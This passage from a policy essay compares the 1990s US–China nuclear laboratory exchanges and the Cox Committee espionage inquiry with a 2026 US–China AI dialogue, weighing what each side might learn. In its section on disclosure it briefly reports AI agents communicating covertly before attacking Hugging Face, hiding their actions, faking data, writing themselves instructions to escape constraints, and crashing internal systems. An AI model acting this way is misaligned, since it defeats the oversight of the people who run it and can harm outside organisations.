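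Agnew's hosts also asked him to pass on a request for help with permissive action links, the locks whose early designs Washington had shared with Moscow. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The refusal came more than 15 years before the espionage inquiry.

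The request suggested to Washington that China lacked such locks. Later visitors concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. They thought some Chinese weapons might produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive accidentally went off at a single point, a weakness few governments would want a rival to know about. Los Alamos scientists reported these conclusions to the Energy Department in 1994 and guessed that Russia might by then have helped China with the locks. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China, and it may have deprived the United States of a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

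### The programme and its limits

In October 1994 Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, at its main site in Mianyang. He wanted a broad scientific partnership like the one Los Alamos had with Russian weapons institutes. His hosts suggested subjects that included shock waves, laser fusion and computational physics, all useful to weapons designers. But the State Department approved only work on nonproliferation and on nuclear safeguards, the measures that keep track of nuclear material. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

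The fullest description of the rules for the exchanges is a chapter by Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, in *The Cox Committee Report* by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), a Stanford University critique of the congressional inquiry. Michael May, a former Livermore director, edited the critique. Officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved each subject in advance. In 1995 they allowed four: protecting and accounting for nuclear material, monitoring technology, atmospheric science related to nonproliferation, and technical ways to check compliance with a treaty banning nuclear tests. They later added export controls.

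The organisers worried that China could use the programme for espionage or to identify experts to target. They also worried that a scientist might discuss something American officials had not yet settled, or confuse ongoing negotiations. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. They also warned American travellers about how people might try to draw information out of them, and questioned them when they came home. Delegations to China travelled as a group with their own interpreters, booked their own hotels and spoke English, even if some members knew Chinese. At the American laboratories, Chinese visitors could enter classified areas only for a courtesy call on the director.

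These precautions covered a small programme, which at its peak paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country paid its own costs. In August 1997, 18 scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for a workshop on how American weapons scientists help their government decide which exports to restrict. At the end, a representative of the Chinese academy said the academy should play a similar role in China, because "the government has to listen to us". According to Prindle, the US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

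In July 1998 the Americans and Chinese demonstrated a system for guarding nuclear material at a civilian laboratory near Beijing. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the nuclear material and the instruments that measured it. The Americans brought sensors, accounting software and a computer that controlled entry and alarms. The two sides also wrote a primer in English and Chinese. Because the system was set up in a demonstration room, the Chinese did not have to show how they guarded the material for their own weapons.

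In 1996 the Americans proposed that scientists from both countries analyse seismic recordings of mining activity, to help them tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's tests, declined. According to Prindle, it feared revealing information that others could use to calculate the yields of past tests. The mine data contained no weapons secrets, but recordings of blasts of known size would have shown how seismic waves travelled through the region. That could have made it much easier to estimate yields from old recordings of Chinese tests. Washington had written its rules to protect American secrets, so the institute had to identify this risk itself.

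The Chinese could also hide a lot from their visitors. On 7 October 1994, during the week Hecker's delegation spent in Mianyang, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, which Hecker did not know at the time. He cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard University, who found that the test demonstrated key principles for a new generation of warheads.

### What the Cox Committee alleged

The House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox in June 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report at the end of the year, and the public version appeared on 25 May 1999.

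The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It predicted that China would use the information in its next generation of weapons. It said that security at the laboratories did not meet "even minimal standards". Much of the public evidence came from a Chinese informant who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995. He brought a classified Chinese document with details of the W-88, the warhead on American submarine missiles.

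The committee said that senior managers of the Chinese academy had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that visits and conferences made Americans easier to target by letting Chinese scientists meet them outside official sessions. Di Capua described this as an allegation that the exchanges were a "pipeline" for nuclear secrets, but in the passages he quoted, the committee claimed only that the exchanges gave Chinese intelligence an opportunity. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who wrote another chapter of the critique, noted that the committee had not traced any specific loss to open scientific exchanges.

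The committee claimed that China used scientific cooperation to gather useful information, and cited as an example a 1998 meeting on high-energy physics between Chinese and American scientists. Panofsky, who attended, wrote that the episode concerned only Chinese funding for basic physics.

The Cox committee had no nuclear weapons experts, according to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying They Beg to Differ*, and its report contained some factual mistakes. For example, it said the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, when the country had deployed three kinds. Jonathan Pollack, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cox Report Was ‘an Exercise in Amateur-Hour Paranoia’*, thought the report was weakest on nuclear espionage, its most important subject. The Arms Control Association reported that two of the committee's Democrats had also criticised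 the report's reliance on worst-case conclusions. One of them, John Spratt, said some of its statements "will not bear scrutiny".

The Stanford group had only the declassified version, and May acknowledged that some of the supporting evidence might still be secret. The group could show that the committee had not publicly proved many of its claims, but not that the claims were false.

### What the other inquiries found

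At the Cox Committee's urging, American intelligence agencies assessed the damage, and a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported on their assessment in April 1999. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. This information had probably sped up Chinese work by showing designers which approaches to pursue. The panel thought China was more likely to have used it in its own designs than to have copied American ones. It could not attribute any improvement in China's deployed forces to the stolen data.

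The agencies could not say how much information China had obtained, or whether it had any blueprints. They listed several possible sources of Chinese progress besides espionage: contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents, and China's own research. They could not determine how much each had contributed, so their assessment leaves open whether scientific contact helped China.

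Former senator Warren Rudman led a study of laboratory security by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. According to Johnston and colleagues, the Rudman panel found that the Energy Department had long resisted security measures, and it proposed moving nuclear weapons work to an autonomous or semi-autonomous agency. Congress created a semi-autonomous one in 1999. The panel's findings give reason to worry about visitors because they show that secrets were poorly protected, but they do not show which secrets leaked or how.

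### Tracing the losses

Investigators never publicly established where China got its information about the W-88. The laboratories had it, but so did other parts of the Energy Department, many parts of the Defense Department and the department's contractors. The programme's workshops could not have been the source, because the Chinese document reached the CIA in 1995 and the workshops began the following budget year. The dates do not rule out the visits of the 1980s.

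The neutron bomb case also seems unrelated to the exchange programme. According to the American Institute of Physics (1999), China obtained classified design data on the W-70, a neutron bomb, from Livermore, and investigators suspected a Taiwanese scientist of passing on neutron bomb information. China tested its own neutron bomb in 1988, six years before the programme began.

Suspicion over the W-88 fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. The government announced in March 1999 that it had fired him for serious security violations. Nine months later he was indicted on charges of transferring huge amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage or giving the information to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count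 of mishandling restricted nuclear weapons information, and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker considers Lee's violations egregious, but the conviction concerned his handling of files at work. It did not establish that China had obtained them or that an authorised exchange had caused a loss.

The case of Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, is more relevant. In December 1997 he pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to create miniature nuclear explosions, during a visit to Beijing in 1985, and to making a false statement about a trip to China in 1997. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, three years' probation, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine. His case shows that a scientist can give away secrets on a professional visit. It is weaker evidence about the exchange programme, because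 the programme's rules on group travel and debriefing did not exist in 1985. But those rules might not have stopped him, since a debriefing depends on the traveller telling the truth.

American companies also disclosed information while trying to help. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral failed. The insurer wanted an independent review, and a Loral employee chaired it at China's request. Chinese engineers had blamed one fault in the rocket's guidance unit, and the reviewers suggested another. Their preliminary report went to China by fax before Loral had asked for US government approval. The reviewers were right, and the Chinese fixed the fault. Loral admitted the mistake voluntarily and paid $14 million in 2002 to settle with the government. The government also fined Hughes, another satellite maker, $32 million.

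The Cox committee believed China could use the correction in its road-mobile missiles, but Johnston and colleagues thought this unlikely because the two kinds of rocket work under different conditions. Either way, the leak happened because engineers from both countries were trying to explain an accident. An incident channel for AI could put American and Chinese engineers in the same position if an agent built in one country damaged systems in both.

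Some of the useful knowledge China gained was never secret. Hecker argues that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular weapons data. Scientists who returned from the United States brought home habits such as checking computer codes against experiments, and the Chinese academy rebuilt itself around research on the American model. Hecker takes this as evidence that China's success did not depend mainly on theft, but it also suggests that ordinary scientific contact gave China something of lasting military value. Much of this knowledge probably came through universities, and guarding classified documents would not have stopped its spread.

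### How the contacts ended

China made the first cancellations. In February 1999, before the public version of the Cox report appeared, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that joint work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. Sha Zukang, China's senior arms control diplomat, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. China then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

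American officials and members of Congress also strongly discouraged contact. In April 1999 the Energy Department shut down the classified computers at the three weapons laboratories for two weeks to introduce new security measures. Later that year Congress required background reviews for citizens of China and other countries on a sensitive list before they could enter non-public areas of a national laboratory. Panofsky feared that restrictions on foreign scientists would make it harder for the laboratories to recruit good American ones, who would not want to work cut off from other researchers.

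*What Are the Coxs Exerting Themselves After?* (1999), a commentary in the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the allegations false and sensational. The allegations also hurt weapons scientists in China. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that the report had been very damaging to the academy and to him personally. Other Chinese nuclear scientists said that much of the public, and even some of their relatives and friends, believed China's weapons pioneers had depended on stolen designs. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals.

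China set conditions for resuming the exchanges. Early in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of weapons research, asked for a letter from a senior Energy Department official stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, favoured resuming the exchanges, but he could get the Bush administration to agree only that the past exchanges had been legal, not that they had been beneficial. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put both statements in writing.

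The two governments found ways to cooperate despite the dispute, mostly in civilian work. American laboratories helped China protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Stanford scholars, whose unofficial contacts with Chinese weapons experts had survived the scandal, organised workshops with them on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. The Chinese academy kept exchanging visits with Russian weapons laboratories, and in 2020 its president wrote that they were still cooperating. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang had called for the American exchanges to resume, beginning with "less sensitive activities".

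The two sides had also wanted different things from the exchanges. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. He wanted to cooperate on basic science, partly because it would help China improve its research more cheaply, and he thought they could do this without discussing classified subjects. An American official worried about proliferation could reasonably have seen Hu's explanation as a reason to refuse.

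### What an espionage inquiry can prove

To measure the damage from a leak, investigators need to know what the rival would have achieved without it. If, for example, China produced a compact warhead in 1996 with the help of stolen information and would otherwise have produced it in 1998, the theft saved two years. But the 1998 date is a guess, and even Chinese designers might not know when they would have succeeded without the theft. The Chinese tests that Hui Zhang describes show that Chinese scientists did much of the work themselves, but they don't settle the question, because designers who had learned from stolen documents which approach to try would still have needed tests to make it work.

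Later events do not settle how much China gained, either. Panofsky predicted in 1999 that China's force of about 20 long-range missiles was unlikely to more than double within a decade. He thought even the worst consequences of losing the W-88 design would not seriously concern the American military. By 2026, Hecker estimated that China had perhaps 600 nuclear weapons and a more advanced missile force. The committee's worry about a stronger Chinese force now looks more reasonable than it did to its critics, but a larger arsenal does not show where the designs came from. Hecker, who had access to both countries' weapons laboratories, thinks the public evidence cannot show how much the stolen information helped China.

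The benefits of contact are also hard to count. American visitors learned who ran China's weapons programme, what its laboratories looked like and how safe its weapons probably were. If a government published a full list of such gains, its hosts would learn what they had revealed and might be more careful next time. Suspected thefts usually get more publicity, especially when members of Congress are looking for someone to blame.

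The Cox Committee complained that the government had never made a definitive assessment of the risks and benefits of scientific exchanges at the weapons laboratories. Jeremiah's panel, which disagreed with the committee about much else, recommended a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China and Russia. Hecker says the government ignored the panel's advice to keep those contacts. In 2004 Los Alamos assessed its own proposals on a smaller scale, listing the likely benefits, risks and precautions for each subject it hoped to discuss with the Chinese academy.

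## Objections to the AI talks, and what each side already knows

The Cox committee complained about the nuclear laboratories' exchanges years after they had begun, but American and Chinese critics objected to the new AI dialogue before its first session. Some fear a bad bargain, which a government can refuse, while others fear leaks that it may never notice.

### American objections

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, made the most detailed objection before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States, and thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using dangerous models. He therefore thinks Chinese officials treat safety talks as a way to get technology that would help them catch up. He cites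 chip smuggling, distillation and the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about American export controls.

Chinese negotiators could get technology by trading safety promises for looser chip controls, or they could learn secrets from what the Americans said. Complaints about export controls are evidence only of interest in a trade, which Washington can refuse. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supports talks but wants Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, as he says it did in 2024. McGuire gives no example of a Chinese official learning a secret at an AI meeting, though both governments would have reason to hide such a case.

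McGuire would accept a dialogue if it covered only safety and if Washington also closed the gaps that let Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American chips. He thinks this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He also writes that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable, and a lead of 18 to 24 months means models about 23 to 64 times as capable. These numbers are very rough because capability has no single scale, but Washington would probably have much more to hide if his plan worked.

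McGuire's plan also needs Beijing to know something about the American lead, because he expects China to accept limits only if it believes that the gap is wide and growing, and that American models threaten its security. An American official who let slip how good an unreleased model was might therefore help to persuade Beijing. In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states likewise compete less when they learn that they are far apart. McGuire does not discuss how much the Americans should reveal to make their lead believable.

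Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the news site Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft, but did not explain how. Chinese delegates could not learn a company's training methods from Treasury officials who don't know them, but they might learn something from the company's engineers. The risk would therefore grow if Washington sent the technical experts whom others want included. Opinion in the Senate did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported a dialogue, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details first.

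*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that an agreement can favour the side that breaks it. It cites Japan, which left the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme. R Street thinks cheating would be even harder to detect in AI, so it recommends dialogue and crisis channels without binding limits.

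A crisis channel can also be one-sided. If each country had ten serious AI incidents in a year, and Washington reported eight while Beijing reported two, Beijing would learn more about American failures than Washington would about Chinese ones. Washington could choose to report no more often than Beijing does, but then it might have to withhold a warning that would have helped both countries.

The Cox committee also worried that meetings help an intelligence service find and approach people with secrets. Such suspicions have reached someone who attended the summits. Jensen Huang briefly stepped down as head of Nvidia over a scandal that included an accusation of spying, and the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was present at the Trump–Xi meetings in Beijing and Washington. China's foreign ministry called the accusation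 groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised company or national secrets. The allegation concerns a private relationship, so it is little evidence of the risk from official talks. But a regular dialogue would give the other side the names of technical staff who are much less famous than Huang and travel with less protection.

### Chinese objections

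Chinese critics fear that Washington will use safety as another reason to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the talks that they could become an attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke, links this warning to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to stay under human control and objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others.

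Chinese military thinkers had similar doubts about arms control long before AI. According to McGuire, leading strategists describe it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire treats these views as a reason to doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement. They also give Beijing reason to suspect that Washington would ask for limits that mattered more to China, which is trying to catch up.

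American policy gives these suspicions some support. McGuire wants safety talks alongside controls that would put China further behind. In July, Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, warned of sanctions after US officials accused a Chinese AI company of copying an American model. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued chip rules that restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The department also sent officials to the Geneva talks in 2024.

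A Chinese delegate therefore has to consider how the same government might use his answers. Suppose he explained that a laboratory had skipped some safety tests for lack of computing power. He would be describing a safety problem, but also showing Washington that its chip controls were working and which kind of work they had limited. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar complaint from Chinese participants at a Shanghai AI conference, who objected to export controls and said that chip limits left less computing power for safety testing. Americans may reasonably wonder whether this is an honest account of a shortage, an argument for more chips, or both.

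Chinese officials can fear AI and still doubt the motives of a rival that proposes to regulate it. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. Around the same time, the foreign ministry accused Washington of fearmongering over AI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper it was a "huge leap" to conclude from Beijing's fear that it would want a negotiated solution, particularly when it believed it was behind.

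### Who sat at the table in Geneva

McGuire and Singer agree with MacCarthy and Schonander that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent foreign policy people. R Street also says the Chinese representatives were not technical.

Beijing sent more than diplomats to the talks, but it may still have sent nobody who could discuss an AI test in detail. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists delegates from the foreign ministry, the ministries responsible for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the party newspaper Global Times, gives the same list. The Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, headed the foreign ministry's department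 for North America and Oceania, and the American co-chairs, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, also held policy jobs. A science ministry can send someone who understands AI testing or someone who manages research budgets, and neither list gives the other delegates' backgrounds.

The two governments' public summaries differ mainly in the complaints they mention. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, compares them. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, but did not explain what misuse it meant. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and pressure". Neither government mentioned the other's complaint. The Chinese summary also covered the risks of AI, its use in the economy and Beijing's wish for the UN to lead on governance, so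 the delegation apparently did more than complain about chips.

The Chinese side had a recent reason to raise the restrictions. Global Times noted a Reuters report from earlier that month that the Biden administration was preparing to limit access to the most advanced AI models. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that such moves suggested American hardliners would not change their attitude. The RSIS (2024) commentary, from a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the two countries cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship, and that export controls would probably remain a source of tension.

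If the American accounts are accurate, Washington probably revealed more in Geneva than Beijing did. When experts explain which risks worry them most, they also reveal their priorities, and a listener can infer capabilities from those. China's complaint about chips revealed very little, because Chinese companies and leaders had already said repeatedly that export controls were their biggest constraint.

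But the mismatch also limited what the Chinese side could learn. An engineer might have asked how a particular test worked, or noticed that an American had avoided a question. A diplomat could take notes home to specialists, but the specialists could not ask follow-up questions. Two teams of engineers would probably reveal more in total than the Geneva delegations did, and the amounts each side revealed would be closer to equal.

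Before the meeting, American technology experts told the Associated Press that the talks might give a glimpse of Beijing's thinking about AI, on which Chinese officials had said little. The Americans seem to have learned mostly about trade. Singer thinks a new conversation could go further because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has built its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

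This time the American side could be the one with less technical expertise. R Street objects that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety. Bessent's staff would have few technical secrets to give away, but they might also fail to understand a Chinese engineer who described an important problem.

### What Washington hopes to learn

Former American officials have replied to the critics that talks provide information about China. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, South China Morning Post, July 2026), she says dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going, how China is pursuing it, and what has succeeded or failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less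 how to exploit it".

Chu answers McGuire and Blumenthal by pointing out that Chinese officials can also reveal information. Her argument also gives Chinese critics a good reason to be careful, since a former American export control official has said publicly that talks can help Washington find weaknesses to exploit. If Beijing is careful, it will send people who know little or tell its delegates to say little, and Washington will learn less than she hopes.

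Thorbecke makes a case that both governments could accept more easily. She wants each side to know enough about the other's fears, and how it manages them, that suspicion does not become an excuse to race. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects leaders on both sides to assume the worst about each other's safety efforts if they cannot see them. This benefit depends mostly on disclosures that each government wants to make. But the two governments would also have to believe each other, and unsupported claims about safety are as hard to check as those about power.

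Whether Chu or her opponents are right depends largely on marginal disclosure, and so on how much each side already knows.

### The open record on American systems

Leading American companies publish safety test results for some of their major models, often in reports called system cards. These reports are detailed enough to let outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing grades to the American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. So Beijing can learn much more from the published record about some American laboratories than about others.

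Some of the most sensitive subjects are already public. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written with help from more than 100 experts, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The Chinese listener in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that American models could give expert help with such a weapon. Helping novices is a different ability, but if she had read the report, she would probably have started well above 20%, and an American remark about biology would have changed her estimate much less. Anthropic's release of its Mythos model in April 2026 also publicly demonstrated new cyberattack abilities, which reportedly raised concern at high levels in both governments.

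American companies have also published accounts of their accidents. Investigators described how OpenAI's agents found a secret way to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents hiding what they had done, faking data or writing themselves instructions to escape constraints. Alex Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no comprehensive federal law requires companies to disclose such incidents publicly. They could therefore publish less in future, especially if Chinese readers seemed to be learning too much.

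AI developers have cut back what they disclose about training data and model size, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, and their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Outsiders can thus learn a good deal about what American systems can do, but less and less about how companies built them. China would therefore learn much more from talks that strayed into training methods than from talks about released models.

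### The open record on Chinese systems

Chinese companies publish fewer safety results, but many of their models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them. American testers don't need Chinese permission to remove a model's safeguards, give it tools and test it repeatedly to find the limits of what it can do. Their results are more convincing than anything a Chinese official could say about the model.

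American companies also learn how good released Chinese models are by using them, so Washington hardly needs talks to find out. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to contain the attack because the safeguards on closed American models got in the way. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that Chinese models account for about 60% of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

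The published safety record is much thinner. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of the models had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm counted only specific results for a named model, not general claims of testing. The companies may have run tests they never published.

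Thorbecke cites a seemingly much higher figure from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, which found that five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with at least one release over the past year. The two figures are compatible because Concordia counts companies that published any results, while SemiAnalysis measures the share of models released with them. A company that released 100 models and published results for one would count as a "yes" for Concordia and as 1% for SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis did not calculate a comparable figure for American developers, so its report doesn't show how large the difference between the countries is.

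Chinese safety research has grown faster than the companies' disclosures. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI's earlier report, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. Monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia's later figures. Concordia also tests models, and in August 2026 it announced in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that the risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. American officials can therefore read a Chinese organisation's view of risky models.

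Beijing also publishes its concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI safety framework covered open-source models, jobs and catastrophic risks in more depth. According to SemiAnalysis, the latest version covers models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China described an official white paper on arms control that warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. The same issue reported that a major state-affiliated think tank considered loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. If a Chinese delegate ranked that danger much higher in a closed meeting, Americans would learn that official thinking had changed, though even this might not be new to them, since Xi and the spy chief have both warned publicly about loss of control.

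An American official told the LA Times that the spy chief's article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official may have been guessing, or repeating what Chinese diplomats had said. But if the remark was based on intelligence, then even without a dialogue it revealed to Beijing that Washington had some knowledge of its private discussions.

Accidents inside Chinese laboratories are harder to see. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese companies' technical papers and found agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers disclosed an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation. Chinese rules from 2025 require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities but do not require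 public disclosure, so Beijing may know of accidents that foreigners do not. Washington could learn more than Beijing from a channel for honestly reporting incidents, because American companies have already published many of their own failures.

The state also controls some of what companies can disclose. Z.ai kept a public list of the software weaknesses its GLM-5.3 model had found. It later removed the list and said future findings would go through state databases.

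Beijing could also limit outsiders' ability to test Chinese models. Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. By late October Concordia was describing new AI export controls, though it did not expect them to end open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains why Beijing might prefer partial limits. Open models help it work around American chip controls and spread Chinese technical standards, but officials also see security risks in them. If Chinese companies kept their strongest models at home, Washington would lose its best independent evidence about them, and what Chinese officials said about the models' abilities would become more useful to Washington.

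### What rivals take without asking

In July 2026 US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's more advanced Fable 5. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Outsiders would need evidence, such as records of the queries, to judge the accusation. American officials disagreed about how worried to be. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and said that leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

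If the accusation is true, distillation gives China training data on a scale that no conversation could. To use invented numbers, a day of interpreted talks might contain 30,000 words, while a company that collected a million answers of 300 words each would have 300 million words of the behaviour it wanted to copy. The real difference is probably also very large. A student model trained on such answers can pick up abilities without its developers understanding how the original model worked.

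McGuire says Chinese companies also get American computing power by buying chips that the controls still allow, renting them through cloud services, smuggling them through other countries, and using American equipment to make them. Only some of this is illegal. In July, the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and others had obtained advanced chips illegally. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so chips matter far more to him than anything a delegate might say.

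Blumenthal's fear of theft is therefore reasonable, but the known accusations concern online access and chip sales, and a meeting adds little to those routes. Critics can reply that these accusations show how determined Chinese companies are, and that a government which benefits from copying is unlikely to ignore an indiscreet engineer. That is a reason to prepare engineers carefully, but a weaker reason to cancel meetings that Treasury officials attend.

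Private contacts don't have to include access to a model either. According to Semafor, The New York Times reported that Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos. The think tank's interest may have shown that it considered Mythos worth studying.

The theft dispute may harm the talks more than the talks harm American secrecy. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, warned in July that Chinese retaliation for sanctions could scuttle both the AI dialogue and the September summit. The summit went ahead, but the episode shows how theft that occurs outside official talks can still end contact, as the theft of warhead designs did in 1999.

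### What only the talks could expose

The table roughly estimates how much discussing each subject could add to what the other side already knows, assuming delegates are careful but not perfect.

| Subject | Likely gain for Beijing | Likely gain for Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Very small; companies publish tests and sell access | Very small; testers can download many models |
| Unreleased models | Large; they show what will soon be possible | Moderate; they show how quickly China is catching up |
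| Accidents | Small for published cases, larger for hidden ones | Large; Chinese companies publish few |
| How developers train models | Large, if engineers discuss it | Moderate; Chinese methods may suit scarce chips |
| When officials would intervene | Large, if they have decided | Large, if they have decided |

Unreleased models are the clearest American secret. American companies can voluntarily submit models to a government testing centre, so officials may know things about a model that customers cannot yet discover. If an official revealed in November what a company planned to release in January, Beijing would gain two months' notice. That might help it prepare a defence against a new kind of cyberattack, or persuade it to fund a method it had doubted. If the company kept the model private for a year, the same remark would help Beijing much more.

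Chinese delegates may have fewer test results to reveal, depending on where they work. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents Chinese experts abroad, but it did not seem set up to test models when the Carnegie Endowment examined it in 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, does run safety tests, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the academy invited companies to register for them. Americans would probably learn more from someone at that academy or at a laboratory, and Beijing has the same reason to keep such people out of the talks.

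Neither the US nor China has published the test result that would make it stop a model's release, and they may not have chosen one. Trump has called the dangers of AI a hoax and said that the only protection the country needs is a strong and smart president, but his administration has also come to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. China reviews models before release, but according to SemiAnalysis, its latest safety framework attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities. If a government hasn't chosen a threshold, a delegate pressed for one could only offer an opinion, which the other side might mistake for a red line.

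## Agendas, briefings and message formats that limit disclosure

Delegations have procedures, most of them older than AI, for controlling what they say and ask. Records show that governments have used these procedures, but rarely how well they worked, because nobody can count the secrets that delegates would otherwise have let slip.

### Before the delegates meet

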